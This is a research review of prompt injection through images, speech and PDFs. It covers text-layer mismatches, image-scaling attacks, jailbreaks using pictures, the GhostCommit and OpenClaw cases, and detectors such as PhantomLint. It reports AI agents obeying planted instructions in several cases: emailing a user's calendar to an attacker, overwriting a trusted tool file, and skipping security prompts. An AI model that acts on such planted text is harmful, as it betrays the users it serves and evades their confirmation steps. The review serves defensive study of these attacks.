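Rendering never made the fixed attacks more successful, and for several models it stopped nearly all of them. But it gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite essentially no protection against adaptive attacks, which when pooled still succeeded in 97.8% of cases. It also did little for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which already resisted most attacks in text. The large gains came on models between these extremes, such as GPT-5.4 mini.

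Haiku's fall from 97.6% to 9.5% is the most impressive figure in the table, but the team had given Haiku a system prompt that told it not to ask the user for clarification. With the default prompt, the reported attacks never succeeded, often because Haiku paused to ask about an unclear payment, as an accounts agent probably should.

AgentDojo's strict scoring could also have made the defence look more effective than it was, since a model that misreads one digit of the attacker's account number fails to achieve the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescored the fixed attacks and counted failed attempts too. Image rates rose by at most 6.2 points, so most of the gap remained.

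They also compared Pictionary with three defences that look for injections in the text. With Pictionary, three attacks from the automated search succeeded 3.6% of the time on each of three models. With DataFilter, which rewrites documents to remove injections, they succeeded between 12.5% and 32.1% of the time, and the other two defences did considerably worse. The team didn't tune the attacks to each defence, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the adaptive tests.

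### What rendering costs

Customer-service agents did almost as well when they read every tool result as an image. On τ²-Bench, which simulates long conversations with customers, task success fell by 0.9 to 2.1 points across three models. Coding agents had more trouble on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real software bugs. GPT-5.4 mini's success rate fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 66% to 57%, while Kimi-K2.6's stayed at 65%. To edit a file, the agent has to quote the existing code exactly, so one misread character makes the edit fail. Haiku's failure rate for such edits rose from 0.8% to 37.4%, although it could often try again.

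When the team asked ten models to copy out AgentDojo pages, each got at least 97.2% of the words right, but Haiku's accuracy dropped to 92.7% on words containing digits, @ signs or web addresses. Many of the errors were in long runs of digits, where a model dropped a zero or repeated a group of digits. An accounts agent with this defence might ignore the stranger's bank details but miscopy the supplier's and pay the wrong account, so ordinary code should check the number against the supplier's record.

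Models can also score lower from images than from text on questions that need facts from several places. Liu and colleagues wrote one such question for each of their documents. Qwen's score from images was 62% of its score from text, and GPT-5-nano's was 89%. The other four models lost little or nothing.

Larger print and higher resolution help a model do its work, but they also make planted commands more effective. On Qwen, enlarging the print from 20 to 32 pixels raised the success of replace commands by more than 25 points, and so did widening the page image from 704 to 1,280 pixels. At the coarsest setting, however, Qwen's answers to ordinary questions got worse.

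Long documents need several images. When Zhang and colleagues rendered long tool results as single tall images, Haiku completed 14% of the tasks, compared with 90% with text, because its provider rejected many of the images. Splitting the text into pages raised completion to 99%. Images also cost more to process, which increased the total bill for the coding and customer-service tasks by 26–55%.

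Pictionary renders every tool result as an image, including the firm's own payment policy, because an agent's software usually can't tell which results an attacker has influenced. The image format therefore separates trusted from untrusted content no better than the tool role does.

Pictionary also does not protect content that is already an image, such as a scan or a screenshot. In the team's tests, the defender's software drew the words the attacker chose, but whoever makes an invoice also chooses its fonts, colors and layout. A later section covers how attackers use that control. A firm could skip OCR and give the model the scan, which would avoid the jump that Liu and colleagues measured but expose the model to everything else on the page. It could instead run OCR and draw the transcript as a new image, though neither paper reports testing that combination.

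### The same gap in speech

Zhang and colleagues repeated the DirectInject test after turning the untrusted documents into synthetic speech, which they gave to two models without transcripts. The attack success rate fell from 27.3% with text to 1.3% with speech for GPT-Audio-Mini, and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Qwen's text figure is hard to interpret because its provider's software rejected one of the seven attacks before the model read it. GPT-Audio-Mini also answered fewer of the user's questions correctly with speech, 91.3% compared with 100% for text. The team presents the method as a proof of concept because speech synthesis adds delay and cost.

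If the result holds more widely, it is a problem for cascaded voice agents, because transcription alone would give the fainter voice on the supplier's voicemail more influence.

Research on conflicting facts has found a similar effect. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) gave models recordings along with transcripts in which one detail, such as a number, was wrong. The prompt warned that the transcript might be wrong and told the model to answer from what it heard. Gemini 2.0 Flash still followed the false transcript 16.6% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 23.2% of the time. When Billa replaced the recording with an accurate transcript, so that both sources were text, those rates dropped to 1.6% and 0.9%. Telling Gemini to transcribe the recording before answering raised its rate of following the false transcript from 19% to 33% in English and Japanese.

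These are old models, and believing a false fact isn't the same as obeying a command. *Do What I Say* (2026) comes closer because it tests harmless instructions. It compares typed and spoken prompts on two open speech models, Phi-4 Multimodal and Qwen2.5-Omni, and reports that typed prompts worked better on tasks with written output, such as translation.

Speech sometimes has more influence than text, however. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) reports that audio models gave in to a user's misleading objection more readily when it was spoken than when it was written. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) found that some models favored an image over a conflicting caption, while others favored the caption. A preference for text is common in these experiments, but not every model has it.

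### How training may produce the gap

Zhang and colleagues trace the gap to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to do what people ask. Before this stage, a model mainly continues text. Developers then train it on written requests paired with good responses. Pictures mostly appear in training as things to describe or answer questions about, and recordings as things to transcribe. A model could easily learn from this that commands come as text and that pictures are material to work on.

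To test this, the team compared four open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on DirectInject. Each cell gives the attack success rate, in percent, before and after tuning.

| Model | Instruction as text | Instruction as image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5 → 26.2 | 0.0 → 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4 → 69.0 | 0.0 → 4.8 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3 → 90.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0 → 57.1 | 2.4 → 4.8 |

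Tuning raised the text rate more than the image rate every time, and much more for two of the models. The largest model, InternVL3.5-38B, fits less well because its base version already had a gap of 47.6 points, which tuning widened by less than five. The paper's main text describes the gap as "largely absent in base models", but its appendix says that the results show amplification and don't prove that tuning is necessary. The tuned versions may also differ from the base models in other ways, since their developers put them through a series of training steps.

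In its other test, the team trained three open models to carry out 12,379 harmless text instructions drawn as images. Afterwards, instructions planted in images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often on DirectInject. This is better evidence because the team controlled what changed. But the team didn't compare these models with ones trained on the same instructions as text, so it's unclear whether the training taught them to follow instructions in images in particular or made them more obedient in general.

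Either way, the protection depends on how developers train their models. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen need to act on what they see, and training them to do so may close the gap by accident. Developers can also train models to resist conflicting instructions in images, as *Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) did with two Qwen models. A firm that relies on the gap would have to measure it again with every new model.

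### Why harmful requests can work better as images

All this seems to contradict a well-known line of research on jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce something harmful. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) tested six open models on harmful requests drawn as images. The models complied with 82.5% of them, compared with 44.8% when the requests were typed. Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones can show the same weakness. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared text versions of 972 harmful requests with versions that put part of the meaning in a picture. Refusals fell by 26 points on GPT-5.4-mini and 22 points on Gemini-3-Flash when the picture was used.

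A written safety reminder doesn't necessarily help. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports that, with such a reminder, the reasoning model LLaVA-CoT complied with no harmful requests given as text but 51.5% of those given as images. Two other models showed smaller increases.

Other studies find little difference, or the opposite result. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on 363 matched pairs of harmful prompts. Attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time with text alone and 24.4% with an image. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found that text worked much better than images on GPT-4o (36% against 8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (47% against 22%), with little difference on Qwen3-VL-4B. Some of the prompts contained strings that an algorithm had tuned to work as text, and on GPT-4o these lost nearly all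 their effect as images.

Attaching a blank image to a request can make a model refuse more or less often, depending on the model. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a plain white image to harmless and harmful requests and tested 17 open models in 22 configurations. Ten configurations became stricter and seven became more lenient.

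The two lines of research fit together once obeying and refusing are separated. For an attack to succeed, the model has to treat the words as something to act on, and then it has to go ahead without refusing:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{acts on the words}) \times P(\text{does not refuse} \mid \text{acts on the words}).$$

In the injection experiments, the user has asked for something else, so the planted words compete with the user's request. A picture lowers the first factor, and the attack usually fails there. In the jailbreak experiments, the user wants the model to act on the picture and typically says so in typed text, so the first factor is high and the result depends mainly on refusal, which a picture may weaken.

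In a test that supports this, Gong and colleagues sent the picture without any typed request. The attack succeeded on 4% of questions with LLaVA, 34% with MiniGPT-4 and none with CogVLM. Adding a harmless-looking typed request to work on the picture raised the success rates to 92%, 90% and 82%. Gong and colleagues describe prompt injection as a "power struggle" between the words in the image and the typed words, whereas in their own attack the two work together.

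The accounts agent falls somewhere between these cases. If the bookkeeper asks for a summary of the invoice, obeying the small print would mean departing from that request, so leaving the page as a picture should help. But "pay whatever is due" is a typed request to act on the payment details on the page, much like the permission that brought Gemini's image rate to 100%. Leaving the page as a picture may then offer little protection.

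## Documents: hidden text, rendered pages and OCR

The bookkeeper's invoice was a scan, so the OCR engine had only pixels to read. Many suppliers email a PDF straight from their accounting software, and a pipeline can read that file's text layer instead of using OCR. This is quick and avoids misread digits, but the model may receive words that the bookkeeper can't see on the page.

### How a PDF stores a page

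A PDF page is a list of drawing commands. A text command supplies a position, a font, a size and a string of character codes. Other commands draw lines, place images, set colors or limit drawing to part of the page. A command can belong to a layer, which a viewer can switch off. A scanned page may contain only one large image, but scanning software often adds its OCR result as invisible text so that people can search the scan.

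A character code is a number. To display it, a viewer looks up the code in the font and paints the corresponding shape, called a glyph. Text extraction software must instead convert the code to a letter. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes the order in which extractors try different methods. They use the font's table mapping codes to letters if it has one. Otherwise, they infer the letters from the glyph names, and if that fails, they treat the raw code as the letter. A passage can also carry replacement text, meant for accessibility and copying, which some extractors return instead of the characters on the page.

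The PDF standard doesn't require the glyph drawn on the page to match the character that software extracts. A font can draw a 3 while its table maps the same code to an 8. Liu and Ming criticize pipelines that assume the two will match. They don't fault the format itself, because it is older than language models and separating display from extraction has good uses.

The file can also list its text in any order, because each piece has its own position on the page. If an invoice has descriptions on the left and amounts on the right, the file may list all the descriptions before the first amount. An extractor that uses the positions can put the rows back together, but one that follows the file's order may separate each description from its amount.

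OCR starts from the rendered page, the image that a viewer would display, so text that leaves no mark on that image cannot reach the model. But an OCR engine doesn't read exactly what a person reads. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a paper about a tool for finding hidden prompts, reports that Tesseract could read text one step away from pure white on a white background. Tesseract can also fail on very small print that a patient person could read. A bookkeeper can therefore see the right account number on an invoice while a text extractor gets a different number and an OCR engine gets the right number plus a sentence too faint for anyone to notice.

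### Three routes from PDF to prompt

| Route | What the model receives | What happens to hidden text | What happens to visible small print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Letters from the text layer | Often gets through | Gets through as ordinary text |
| OCR of the rendered page | Letters recognized from pixels | Stays out, unless it leaves a faint trace | Gets through as ordinary text, perhaps with errors |
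| Page images to a multimodal model | The pixels themselves | Stays out, unless it leaves a faint trace | Gets through as part of the picture |

For hidden text, running OCR on the rendered page or giving the model an image of it is much safer than extracting the text from the file. For visible small print, page images may be safer than OCR, because models tend to follow instructions in OCR transcripts more often than instructions in images of the same pages.

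Services can also combine routes or switch between them. A service that gives the model both a page image and the extracted text is still exposed to any hidden text that extraction picks up. Two text-based routes can also differ. Murray found that pdftotext, a widely used extractor, left out text on a layer that was switched off, while ChatGPT could still read it. Someone who uploads a PDF to a chatbot usually can't tell which route it will take.

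### Twenty-five mismatches between text and page

Liu and Ming searched for these mismatches systematically. They used a language model to go through machine-readable tables of the PDF standard and suggest where programs might handle a file differently. They then built 532 groups of test files and ran them through several open-source PDF programs. In 154 groups, the programs rendered the page differently or extracted different text, including 72 where the extracted text differed. After merging cases with the same cause, they confirmed 25 "extraction gaps", in which the page looks normal but at least one program extracts text that differs from what the page shows.

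Eleven of the gaps involve hidden text, which may be white, transparent, microscopic, covered by another object or beyond the edge of the page. In three more, the letters encoded in the file differ from the ones displayed on the page. Three change the reading order. The remaining eight come from incomplete font information, so each extractor infers the letters in its own way.

All 16 PDF tools that the team tested had gaps. Pdfium, the PDF engine in Google's Chrome browser, had 22 of the 25, and PyPDF, a popular Python library, had 20. LlamaParse, built for language model pipelines, had 10. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest, with 9, though in each of those cases the text it extracted differed from the page it displayed.

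The team then tested seven commercial services in March 2026, through both their APIs and their web chat products. The table shows how many of the 25 gaps changed a model's answer at least once.

| Service | API | Web chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (a different model on each route) | 17 | 13 |
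| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |

A single success counted as exposure, but most of the API results were stable. Of the 169 combinations of service, gap and task in which the attack ever succeeded, 161 saw it succeed in at least eight of ten tries. When the team removed the mismatch and kept everything else, none of 1,260 runs produced the planted content.

Vendors have since replaced most of these models, but the results are still useful because they depended mainly on the software that reads the PDF. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ a lot in ability, yet they had the same 15 gaps through Anthropic's API. GPT-5.4 had 21 gaps through OpenAI's API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. A more capable model doesn't help much if it receives the wrong text and has no image of the page to compare it with.

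Gemini's perfect score in web chat depended on the length of the document. When the team added harmless pages before the page with the mismatch, Gemini still had no gaps at 40 or 80 total pages, but it had 21 at 120 pages. The service probably handled shorter files as page images and switched to text extraction for long ones, perhaps to save money. It gave the user no sign of the change. A firm that tested the service only with one-page invoices would not have learned how it reads a long contract.

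### Why a hidden instruction isn't necessary

In all these tests, the planted text was a false claim or a wrong answer, never a command. The user asked for a summary or a short fact from the document. In one example, the page displayed a review code, and the text layer contained the same code with three extra characters at the end. The attack succeeded if the model returned the longer code.

Most defences against prompt injection don't help here. A filter that looks for commands will miss the hidden text because it contains none. A model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly will still give the wrong code, because the user asked what the document contains and the model answers from the text it received. Kimi's software seemed to remove many separate hidden paragraphs, but it usually let through a few hidden characters at the end of a visible line.

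A wrong account number in the invoice's text layer would be enough to misdirect the accounts agent's payment. The bookkeeper has already told the agent to "pay whatever is due", so it would send the money to that number. If the bookkeeper opened the invoice afterwards to check, the page would show the supplier's real account.

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tried something similar with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five questions, a worked example and an optional challenge. A second version looked identical, but its text layer added a sixth question, an ordinary quadratic equation. The text layer also swapped the order of two visible questions and included several odd requests to AI solvers, such as one to name the model. Howard gave each version to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete answer sheet.

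Both assistants correctly solved the sixth question when it was in the file. Neither carried out the odd requests, and both kept the visible questions in their printed order. Claude wrote that the extra question wasn't on the printed page and that it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions, but it still solved the question.

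Howard ran each version once per assistant and didn't control how either assistant read the PDF, so the experiment can't give a failure rate. The assistants recognized text written as a command to them, but the sixth question looked like part of the job. A real agent would face the same problem with an extra line item on an invoice.

### Hidden text in courts and peer review

In July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer who was suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut's Superior Court filed a motion containing tiny white text that asked any AI model reviewing it to agree with the filing. Koebler (2026) reported in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that the court noticed the text because the document had more white space than the plaintiff's other filings. Judge Walter Spader Jr. said the court did not use AI to process documents.

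The plaintiff called the hidden text an audit of the court's systems. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes the court's description of more white text in later filings, including a greeting and a hidden link to a video. The judge sanctioned the plaintiff in a decision that Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026) dates to 6 August. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that the plaintiff lost the right to file electronically and that this may be the first documented attack of its kind on an American court. Spader wrote that a filing's integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote".

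Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports a similar attempt, in which the court's own AI flagged hidden text calling for superficial scrutiny and the lawyers received a $16,000 fine.

Neither case shows hidden text changing a decision. Better evidence that it works outside a laboratory comes from ICML, a large machine learning conference, which used it on its own reviewers. The organizers put text in the papers' PDFs that a language model could read but a person wouldn't see, then looked for its effects in the reviews. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers linked to them had broken its rules on AI use. The organizers could only detect these reviewers this way if the reviewers' models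 received the hidden text and acted on it.

Job applicants also hide prompts in their CVs. Murray searched the web and collected 113 documents with hidden prompts, of which 65 were CVs. Almost all the CVs contained an instruction to recommend the candidate. One of the preprints had a hidden prompt that would reveal whether a reviewer had used a language model. ICML later used a similar method.

### Looking for evidence in the file

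A text filter that runs after extraction must classify hidden text without the color, size and position that made it suspicious. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure how much that loss matters.

One dataset of hidden instructions in PDFs starts with 4,983 generated one-page documents, based on fourteen templates that include invoices, memos and course handouts. These documents yielded 29,322 PDFs, of which 9,774 contain hidden instructions. The rest are either clean originals or harmless variants called matched confounders. The variants make the test harder, because a detector can't succeed just by recognizing that a program has altered the file. All versions of a document are kept together in either the training data or the test data.

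PromptGuard, Meta's prompt-injection classifier, caught only 25% of the injected files from their extracted text. Detectors that used only the PDF's structure were also weak. A hybrid that used both structure and extracted text caught 971 of the 973 injected files in a test set of 2,919 and raised 78 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.960 (a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine).

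Judging from the reported totals, all 78 false alarms were on matched confounders. The detector wrongly flagged about 8% of those and none of the clean originals, so its usefulness depends on how many ordinary files resemble the confounders. If ten of 10,000 incoming invoices had hidden text and the overall false-alarm rate of 4% held, the bookkeeper would have to look through about 400 harmless invoices to find the ten bad ones.

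A detector's score can also be inflated when one generator produces all the attacks in a benchmark. A simple model that counted words in the extracted text scored perfectly, but it had learned to recognize markers that the generator put around every hidden instruction. The team removed those markers from the hybrid's input and didn't count the simple model's score as a success. The hybrid also had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of attack. When its training data left out attacks that hide the message as an acrostic, it ranked the injected file above its harmless twin only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

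Thienpreecha and Subramanian left out scanned documents, pipelines that rely only on OCR, and attackers who adapt to the detector. They wanted to find out whether the PDF itself held enough evidence before dealing with OCR errors. That is a reasonable first step, but the benchmark doesn't cover the invoice the bookkeeper scanned, which has no text commands for a detector to inspect.

### Comparing the text layer with the page

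Instead of listing every way to hide text, software can check whether the stored text appears on the page. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, does this for PDFs and web pages. It takes one block of stored text at a time and looks for passages similar to a short list of phrases that are common in hidden prompts. If it finds one, it renders the part of the page where the block should be and runs OCR on that image. Let $T$ be the words in the stored block, $O$ the words that OCR finds, and $S$ the suspicious words. The tool flags

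$$S \cap (T \setminus O),$$

which means the suspicious words that are in the file but not on the page. Because OCR can read nearly white text, the tool first blurs areas of low contrast.

PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in all 26 test files Murray made, which covered nine ways of hiding text, and in all 113 real documents. To measure false alarms, Murray ran it on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025. It flagged three (0.092%), all because of OCR errors. It took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop.

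PhantomLint's false-alarm rate is impressive, but its perfect detection rate on real documents probably overstates how well it detects hidden prompts. Murray found most of those documents by searching the web for stock phrases, several of which closely match the ones on PhantomLint's list. A hidden prompt in unusual words would have been harder for Murray to find and for the tool to detect.

The phrase list also limits what the tool can protect against. Howard's sixth question doesn't resemble any phrase on the list, so PhantomLint would probably never have compared that part of the page. It would also be unlikely to catch a wrong account number in the text layer, because an account number doesn't look like a prompt and the tool ignores numbers when identifying hidden words. It would miss a change in reading order too, since both versions contain the same words.

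A firm could drop the phrase list and compare all the text, but then every OCR error would look like a mismatch. Comparing only the payee, the account number and the amount would be more practical for an accounts agent. If the two readings differ, the agent should stop and ask. Neither Murray nor Liu and Ming tested a check like this, although Liu and Ming suggest comparing the two views as a longer-term defence.

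The team built a scanner that looks for the structures behind their 25 gaps without rendering the page. It takes under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering and OCR on the same computer. It flagged all 25 test files, as expected, since the team had written its rules for those gaps. It also flagged the fonts in 6.81% of 4,722 ordinary academic papers. The team examined 30 of these papers by hand and found nothing malicious, mostly fonts from LaTeX, the typesetting system that many researchers use. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a closer look, not to block files.

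Applied to the invoice, a full comparison of the text layer with OCR of the page would have mixed results:

| What somebody did to the invoice | Would the comparison catch it? |
|---|---|
| Added bank details in white text | Yes |
| Put a different account number in the text layer | Yes, if the comparison includes numbers |
| Reordered the text so that amounts match the wrong items | Only if it also checks the order, which may cause false alarms on ordinary tables |
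| Added text that OCR can read but a person can't | Not without a step such as blurring |
| Sent a scan with no text layer | No, because there is nothing to compare |
| Printed new bank details in small type below the footer | No |

The small type in the last row gets through because the comparison tests only whether the two versions agree. Liu and Ming define that agreement in terms of $V(D)$, the claims that a person can see in document $D$, and $X_e(D)$, the claims that extractor $e$ returns. Extraction is sound if no claim in $X_e(D)$ that matters to the task is missing from $V(D)$ or contradicts it. It is complete if it leaves out nothing in $V(D)$ that would change the result. The small type is on the page, so it belongs to $V(D)$, and an extraction that dropped it would be incomplete. PhantomLint likewise correctly flagged none of the six documents in Murray's collection whose prompts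 were visible.

Comparing the text layer with the rendered page is still worthwhile because it shows whether a person reviewing the page is checking the same text the agent will use. If the account numbers differ, a bookkeeper could read every line of an invoice carefully and still approve a payment to somebody else.

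## Images: resizing, text recognition and captioning

A photo has no text layer to compare with what a person sees, but the model may still receive a different picture from the one on the bookkeeper's screen. The customer's photo of the dented kettle might be 4,000 pixels wide, and many AI products shrink large images before a model reads them. A pipeline may then run OCR on the smaller copy or ask a captioning model to describe it. Shrinking can make words appear that weren't visible before. OCR separates words from the objects they were on, and captioning can restate a stranger's words as the model's own description.

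### How shrinking a picture can reveal text

To cut an image to a quarter of its width and height, software has to replace every 16 pixels with one. It usually calculates the brightness $y$ of each new pixel as a weighted average of old pixels nearby:

$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Shrinking an image can combine each block of 16 pixels into one. If all 16 have equal weight, the small picture looks like the large one seen from further away. But nearest-neighbor scaling, the simplest method, copies one pixel and ignores the other 15. Bilinear and bicubic scaling are smoother, but they still give some pixels more weight than others. An attacker who knows the weights can put different content in the pixels that count most, so that it appears in the small picture. A person looking at the full-size photo mostly sees the other pixels, which might show an ordinary kettle.

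SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that earlier image scaling attacks mainly targeted older computer vision systems, which needed every image to be the same size. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* that these attacks also worked on AI assistants with access to people's data.

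The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, connected to Zapier, a service that lets one program operate others. A user gave the assistant an image that looked harmless. The shrunken copy contained readable instructions, and the assistant followed them by emailing data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The email needed no approval because Zapier's default configuration let every tool call run without confirmation.

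The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio (Google's site for developers), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI agent. Products use different scaling methods, so the team first had to identify each product's method with test images. The team didn't measure how often the attack succeeded.

Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image, but the model received the smaller copy. Gemini CLI showed no preview. Even a careful user of Vertex AI Studio could inspect and approve an image the model never received, just as a bookkeeper might check a PDF's visible page while the agent works from its text layer.

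Trail of Bits recommends that developers stop shrinking images and limit upload size instead. If software has to transform an image, it should show the user a preview of exactly what the model will receive, even in command-line tools and APIs. A preview helps only if somebody looks at it, though, and the accounts agent is meant to save the bookkeeper from looking at every photo. The company considers the strongest defence to be a more general rule that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive tool call unless the user explicitly confirms it. That rule would have protected the calendar even if the instructions had been in large letters on the original.

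Google's response is known only secondhand. According to a summary by AllMind, a market news site, Google acknowledged the research but attributed the risk to users who turn off safeguards, not to its products' default configuration. Both companies may be right about the defaults, since Gemini CLI could be safe as installed and become unsafe when a user accepts Zapier's settings, perhaps without realizing that the settings remove the confirmation step. Neither AllMind nor SecurityWeek mentions any change to how Google's products resize images.

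### How often hidden text survives

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They generated 300 pictures of busy textures, such as leaves and woven cloth, with letter shapes worked into them. Shrinking a picture drastically smooths away the texture and leaves the letters. They counted an attack as successful if a model couldn't report the hidden text from the picture at 512 × 512 pixels but could from a shrunken copy.

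At 64 × 64 pixels, the attack succeeded 58.75% of the time on average across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. The team describes this setting, which is about the size of an icon, as a stress test. The average fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. These figures measure whether a model read the hidden text, not whether it followed the instructions. When the team placed the pictures in web pages for a browser agent, the agent acted on the instructions about 4% of the time.

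*Chameleon* (2025) reports much higher success rates, 87–91%, for an attack that adapts to its target and changes the image in ways people wouldn't notice. Each attack took 12 to 16 queries on average. Zhao's team fixed its pictures before querying any of the four models, which probably explains part of the difference. A customer who sends one photo to an unfamiliar firm is in much the same position as Zhao's team, while someone who can practise on the same product has a better chance.

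Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, ScaleGuard, which checks whether a picture means the same thing at different sizes. It reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. Against pictures designed to evade it, it reduced the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%, and it rejected none of the clean pictures in the test. The check detects only mismatches, as does comparing a PDF's text layer with its page. The sticker on the kettle's box would pass, because its text is the same at every size.

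Ordinary image processing can also destroy an attack. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) computed faint pixel changes that steered agents running on Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, towards misleading goals in 94.22% of cases. Saving the images as JPEGs reduced this to 3.56%, because compression discards fine detail. These attacks needed full access to the model and mostly failed on other models, so a firm that uses a commercial model has less reason to worry about them. Still, a pipeline that compresses and shrinks every photo could disrupt one attack while completing another.

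### Reading text in photos and screenshots

Position matters even more for text in a photo than for text on a page. The kettle photo might show the maker's name on the kettle, a voltage label on its base and the sticker on the box. A person can see which words belong to which object, but an OCR engine that returns plain text puts them all in one list, where the sticker's sentence might come straight after the maker's name.

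Screenshots have the same problem, since one image can include the user's email, an advertisement and a stranger's comment. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* discusses findings by the browser company Brave's security team that screenshots can contain instructions a person can't see. The team found weaknesses in Perplexity's Comet and other AI browsers, and called indirect prompt injection a "systemic challenge" for all such products. These browsers act with the user's logins, so an agent that summarizes a public forum post may also be able to reach the user's bank account.

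Strong current models still obey some instructions in images. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one line of text added to an image could make a model call a tool the attacker chose. The user had asked for something unrelated, such as the contents of one field on a form. The attack succeeded only if the model produced a working tool call with the right function name and arguments, so a single misspelling could make it fail. An automated attacker revised the line after each failure.

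The attack success rate was 47% on GPT-5.5, 47% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Earlier methods reached at most 18% on the commercial models. The rates for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are about three to four times those of the adaptive image attacks in the Pictionary tests, though the two sets of tests used different tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, models' general tendency not to follow instructions in pictures gives limited protection against an attack designed for pictures.

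Chen's team also tried giving the models OCR text instead of the image and repeating the user's request after it, a defence called a sandwich. The attack then succeeded between 5% and 21% of the time on the three commercial models. Planted instructions are usually more effective after OCR (the modality gap), but the attacker had tuned these to work in images, and the repeated request may account for much of the fall in success. OCR can be a reasonable choice if the pipeline treats the text as untrusted, which the hurried developer's pipeline doesn't do.

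Attack success rates vary widely in these tests of agents that work from screenshots. Zhao's browser agent acted on hidden text about 4% of the time, but the attacker couldn't adjust the pictures. Chen and colleagues used visible text and let the attacker keep trying, though their main test measured single tool calls rather than long browsing sessions. A firm should probably plan for the higher rates, because an attacker can practise on the same commercial model the firm uses.

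An instruction in an image can also keep affecting an agent after the agent has processed the image. The team set up OpenClaw, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its default configuration and connected it to a public Discord channel. An image from an untrusted user made the agent overwrite TOOLS.md, a file it treats as trusted guidance about its tools. When the same user later asked the agent to run code from the internet, the altered file led it to skip the usual security prompts. By then the untrusted user's words were ordinary text in one of the agent's own files, with nothing to connect them to the image.

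### GhostCommit and the image nobody reviewed

A conversion can also leave out an image. Hyrax's *Ghostcommit and HalluSquatting* (2026) describes GhostCommit, a proof of concept that Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City published in July 2026. GhostCommit concerns pull requests, in which a programmer asks a project to accept changes. People review these requests, increasingly with help from AI.

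Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes an attack that begins with a pull request. The pull request includes an image containing instructions and an AGENTS.md file that points to the image. Projects use AGENTS.md to tell AI coding agents how to work on their code. A reviewer may read the code and skip the image. After the project accepts the changes, a coding agent working on another task reads AGENTS.md, opens the image and follows the instructions. The aim was to steal secrets, such as the passwords and access keys that programs use.

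The research group titled its own account *We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it.* NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* attributes the weakness to a difference in abilities, since coding assistants can now read images while the review process still handles only text. To a text-only reviewer, the image is little more than a file name. (Attackers can also conceal text in an image's underlying data, where a tool has to decode it.)

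The AGENTS.md file matters as much as the image, because a coding assistant normally follows its project's instruction files and gives some of their authority to an image they point to. A reviewer who approves the file without opening the image has approved instructions they haven't read. It would be safer to treat anything an instruction file points to as part of that file, and to refuse the change until somebody has reviewed all of it.

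As with the PDF attacks, the software around the model affected the outcome. Malwarebytes reports that the same Claude Sonnet model followed the instructions in two coding tools but refused in Anthropic's Claude Code. A test of the model alone would miss these differences.

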